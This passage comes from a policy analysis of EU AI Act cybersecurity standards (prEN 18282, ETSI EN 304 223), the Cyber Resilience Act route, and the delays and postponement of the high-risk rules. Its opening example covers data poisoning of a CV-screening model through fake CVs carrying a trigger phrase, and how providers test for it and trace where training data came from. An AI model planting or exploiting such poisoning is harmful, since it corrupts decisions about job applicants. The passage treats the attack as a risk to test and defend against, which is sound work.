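To test resistance to poisoning, the provider could add known numbers of fake CVs to a copy of the training data, retrain the model and measure how far applications with the phrase rise in the ranking. If they rise by more than a limit set in advance, the system fails the test. The provider would then have a risk analysis, a justified set of measures and a test result.

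EN 304 223 would lead the same provider to focus more on where the data came from. ETSI warns that developers may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it. They should record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. If a researcher later reports the fake CVs, the provider can look up whether it collected them and which versions of the model they affected.

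Other ETSI provisions add to this evidence. The provider must analyse threats, and its threat modelling should address data poisoning. It must check and clean the data, and repeat the process when it revises the model in response to feedback. It must also test the system before release and maintain incident and recovery plans. ETSI recommends that system operators, here the employers who run the software, analyse their logs for signs of poisoning, but the provider cannot be sure that they will.

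Neither file is conclusive for a regulator. If the Commission had cited prEN 18282 in its present form, the regulator would have to presume that the provider met the AI-specific part of Article 15(5), but could rebut that presumption, perhaps by showing that a realistic attack defeats the system. The provider would also have to prove separately that its conventional security is adequate, that its data meet Article 10 and that the rankings are accurate.

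A provider with only the ETSI file must also show that its checks suit the risks of a hiring system and that its general incident plan works for poisoned data. It also needs a measured result, because ETSI requires security testing but does not specify a test for poisoning. The provider could use the test from prEN 18282 and keep ETSI's record of sources. Together, these would probably be stronger evidence than either standard alone.

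For now, providers can also consult national guidance, such as the guide to the cybersecurity requirement published by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. The guide sets out measures, includes a self-assessment questionnaire, and gives some idea of what one authority may look for.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

ETSI's standards could gain legal effect under Article 15 by another path. Article 12 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) deems a high-risk AI system compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it is also a product within the scope of that law and meets three conditions:

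- the product fulfils the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of Annex I;
- the manufacturer's processes fulfil the requirements in Part II, which concern the handling of vulnerabilities;
- the EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The rule does not extend to accuracy and robustness, which the provider must prove under the AI Act in the usual way.

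The condition on the declaration prevents manufacturers from using Article 12 to avoid the AI-specific rules. A product could have secure default settings and timely updates and still be vulnerable to data poisoning. According to Recital 77 of the EU AI Act, the risk assessment should therefore consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. prEN 18282 or EN 304 223 could help a manufacturer show that it has considered them.

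Not every high-risk system can use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software with a data connection, but excludes medical devices and most vehicles. CV-screening software that an employer installs would normally qualify. A service that runs only on a website probably would not, because the law covers remote processing only as part of a product.

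The compliance dates also differ by nine days. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an EU notice on the 2026 reform, gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which stand-alone high-risk systems must comply with the AI Act. The law firm Hannes Snellman gives 11 December 2027 for Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act.

ETSI matters here because the Commission's request under the Cyber Resilience Act names it. If the Commission cites an ETSI standard under that law, products that conform to the standard are presumed to meet the essential requirements it covers. That presumption can help the manufacturer meet the conditions of Article 12. EN 304 223 has no such status because it is not a response to that request either.

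The ETSI drafts with this potential are standards for particular types of product. The draft on antivirus software, EN 304 619, was at the enquiry stage in July (ETSI, 2026). ETSI also has drafts on operating systems (EN 304 626; ETSI, 2025) and on firewalls and intrusion detection (EN 304 636), and it is working on standards for network interfaces (EN 304 625) and smart home assistants (EN 304 631).

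Few of these products are likely to be high-risk AI systems. A recital of the AI Act states that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, which removes the most obvious way for a firewall or antivirus program to become high-risk. Overlap is more likely for internet-connected toys, because the Cyber Resilience Act lists some of them as "important products" and AI in toys can be high-risk.

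For important products, a harmonised standard can also affect who carries out the assessment. A system that falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act normally follows the AI Act's procedure. But if that procedure would be internal control, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act generally keeps that Act's stricter procedures for the cybersecurity requirements of important products. In the lower-risk class of these products, which includes operating systems and certain connected toys, a manufacturer needs harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable cybersecurity certificate to avoid third-party assessment. A manufacturer that applies a cited ETSI standard could therefore avoid paying an outside assessor.

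The CV-screening provider would gain little from this, because none of the listed ETSI drafts covers recruitment software. The provider would have to rely on the general standards that CEN and CENELEC are preparing for all products, or on its own evidence. It could use EN 304 223 only as supporting evidence for the statement about Article 15 in its declaration of conformity.

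## Why the harmonised standards are late and what follows

The Commission wanted all the harmonised standards by 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC finished the first, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026, and the Commission cited it in October. As of June 2026, the two organisations planned to publish the cybersecurity standard in January 2027. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The first of these rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026, before the Commission had cited any standard.

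### The missed deadlines

The European Commission's December 2022 draft request set a deadline of 31 January 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays", according to the recitals of the Commission's 2025 decision. The Commission therefore gave them until 31 August 2025, but it adopted that decision only on 23 June, ten weeks before the new deadline.

Other dates in the decision suggest the deadline was never realistic. The two organisations had two months to submit an updated work programme, so the programme could arrive about a week before the standards were due. Progress reports were due every three months, so the first would have come after the deadline. The Commission did ask the organisations to tell it promptly if they needed more time.

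JTC 21 was still developing the standards three weeks after the deadline, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to Member State officials. Smith reported in an online newsletter that CEN and CENELEC expected to adopt them in 2026. The high-risk rules were then still due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

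The missed deadline also satisfies one of the conditions under which the Commission may adopt common specifications.

### The causes of the delay

JTC 21 started work before the law was finished. The Commission based its first request, in May 2023, on its own proposal for the Act, which did not enter into force until 1 August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes several changes that Parliament and the Council made in between, including a new chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Commission announced in February 2024 that it intended to revise the request, but took another 16 months to do so. Until then, the drafters had reason to expect that their detailed instructions would change.

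The subject was also new. Product standards traditionally deal with health and safety. For AI, the Commission also wants standards that help to eliminate or minimise risks to fundamental rights, with objectively verifiable criteria and test methods where applicable. Engineers can measure how hot a device gets, but they have no comparable method for measuring how far a recruitment system threatens the right to equal treatment. The Commission gave the "technically complex and novel" subject matter as its reason for a new deadline. The novelty of the subject explains less of the delay to the cybersecurity standard, which is closer to ordinary engineering.

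JTC 21 could make only limited use of existing international standards. European bodies normally prefer them, and an agreement with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, lets CEN adopt an ISO standard in full. For the AI Act, however, the Commission ruled out basing a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC text unless the text is compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard on AI management systems, did not meet this condition. According to the Commission, its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission requested a new standard. That standard, EN 18286, was the first to be ready, so the lack of a suitable international text cannot be the whole explanation for the delay.

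Reaching consensus also takes time. National bodies from 34 countries belong to CEN and CENELEC, and JTC 21 set up a task group on inclusiveness, which ran workshops and surveys to bring in more people. The Commission has supported participation through StandICT, an EU-funded programme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts, though not only for work on AI. It is hard to tell how many months broad participation added, but CEN and CENELEC have acknowledged that they must balance it against timely delivery.

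The Commission's assessment accounts for a smaller share of the delay. Its main review comes after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, so it postpones the standard's legal effect but cannot have caused them to miss a deadline for delivering the texts. Commission officials also comment during drafting, which may slow a draft but makes a late rejection less likely.

### The exceptional measures of October 2025

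The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, met on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed on a package to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes.

First, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. CEN-CENELEC did not name the six. The quality management standard was probably not among them, since its public enquiry was only weeks away. prEN 18282 may have been one of them, because its enquiry was already overdue.

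Second, a draft that received a positive vote at public enquiry could be published without the usual formal vote on a revised text. JTC 21 would then address the comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

A small group can settle a text faster, but it also gives a few people more influence over the text. Less than three weeks earlier, the European Ombudsman had already opened her inquiry into the transparency of the AI standards work. In response to concerns about openness, CEN-CENELEC said that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry stage would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. It also said that it had consulted the organisations that represent small businesses and societal interests, and called the measures exceptional and temporary.

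That defence is reasonable for the drafting group but weaker for the missing vote. A national body could support a draft at the enquiry, point out a serious error and then see the error published. A promise to correct it in the next version would only partly help, because the Commission could cite the first version in the meantime and providers would build their procedures around it. The revised version would then need its own adoption and citation. Skipping the vote could even cause delay if the Commission found the error during its assessment and refused to cite the standard.

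The target was also too late for the original timetable. The standards were planned for the last quarter of 2026, but the first high-risk rules were due to apply from August that year.

### The timetables of prEN 18282 and EN 304 223

CEN-CENELEC had planned to open the public enquiry on prEN 18282 by 27 August 2025, four days before the Commission's deadline for the finished standard. The standard would therefore have missed the deadline even if the enquiry had opened on schedule. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and closed in July. As of June, the planned publication date was 12 January 2027, just after the target of late 2026.

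If the national bodies approved the draft at the enquiry and JTC 21 uses the shortcut, the published standard will be close to the May text. Comments on the gaps in that text would then have to wait for the second version.

ETSI moved faster than CEN-CENELEC, publishing its baseline requirements as TS 104 223 in April 2025 and approving them as EN 304 223 about eight months later, in December. CEN-CENELEC's plan for prEN 18282 also allows about eight months from the opening of the enquiry to publication. The two organisations therefore seem to need similar time to turn a mature text into a European Standard, and most of the difference arose earlier, during drafting. JTC 21's proposal used the AI Act as it stood in March 2024, and the committee then took roughly two years to reach the enquiry, whereas ETSI could start from the British code of practice.

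ETSI also did not have to cover Article 15(5), write an Annex ZA or persuade the Commission to cite its text. It could leave some provisions as recommendations, whereas JTC 21 had to set out measures and tests that an authority could accept as evidence of compliance with the law. ETSI's speed therefore does not show that it would have answered the Commission's request any sooner than JTC 21.

EN 18286 is a better guide to what may happen to prEN 18282, because the same committee drafted it in response to the same request. Its enquiry was due to open within weeks of the October 2025 meeting, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. That is again about eight months, so the January date for prEN 18282 looks achievable.

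The Commission's request, however, expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the planned publication date, which leaves little room for further delay. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the status of one adopted after the request expires would be uncertain. The Commission could resolve this by extending or replacing the request, as it did in 2025.

### The status of the requested standards

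EN 18286 is the first standard the Commission has cited under the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October 2026, when Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 took effect. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

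On 30 July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented EN 18286 as the first published standard supporting the Act, so none of the other standards was out by then. The drafts iTeh lists under the request include one on logging events in AI systems and one on evaluating computer vision.

| Area of the request | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October 2026 |
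| Cybersecurity | Enquiry on prEN 18282 from May to July 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Record-keeping | Draft on event logging; unpublished at the end of July 2026 |
| Accuracy | Draft on computer vision, which covers only one kind of system; unpublished at the end of July 2026 |
| Risk management, datasets, transparency, human oversight, robustness, conformity assessment | Unpublished at the end of July 2026 |

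The one cited standard helps providers with their internal procedures. It does little to help them meet the requirements on the AI system itself, such as human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, which make up most of the standardisation request.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

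| Type of system | Original date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Missing standards were a central reason for the change. Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, the rules would have started only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the dates in the table as the latest possible start. Smith reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, had also said that standards and guidelines must be in place before the Act starts to apply. The final regulation instead sets fixed dates, which providers can plan around, but the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

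The EU also had broader aims. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) notes that the reform was presented in terms of simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give Brussels more time. In Raposo's view, the real problem is that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not change.

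The criticism is fair about the substance of the high-risk requirements, since most of them survived the reform. But the standards process needed more time. The Commission cited EN 18286 ten weeks after the original start date, so without the postponement every provider of a stand-alone high-risk system would have had to show compliance before any standard had been cited. The drawback is that job applicants, borrowers and others whom these systems assess must wait longer for the Act's protection.

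### How much time providers would have

The useful period for a provider runs from a standard's citation to the date the rules apply. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. If prEN 18282 appears on 12 January 2027 and the Commission again takes about three months, it would cite the standard in mid-April.

| Date of citation | Time until 2 December 2027 | Time until 2 August 2028 |
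|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Mid-April 2027 | 7½ months | 15½ months |
| 1 July 2027 | 5 months | 13 months |

A February citation is plausible only for standards published by about the start of November 2026. For cybersecurity, the April date is more realistic, but it assumes that neither publication nor assessment is delayed. The provider in the CV-screening example would then have seven and a half months to complete the steps in prEN 18282. That could be enough for a company that already does most of this, but might not be if it has to retrain its model after a failed test.

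Providers of biometric systems are in a harder position because they can avoid a notified body only if cited standards or common specifications cover all the requirements. Their preparation time therefore depends on the last citation. If six standards were cited in February and the seventh in July, providers would have five months left to prepare.

Providers can start work before the Commission cites a standard. National standards bodies sell the published standards and the enquiry drafts, and a provider that follows them early can correct its documentation later. It may have to redo some of the work if the Commission cites a standard with a restriction or JTC 21 changes a requirement in the next version.
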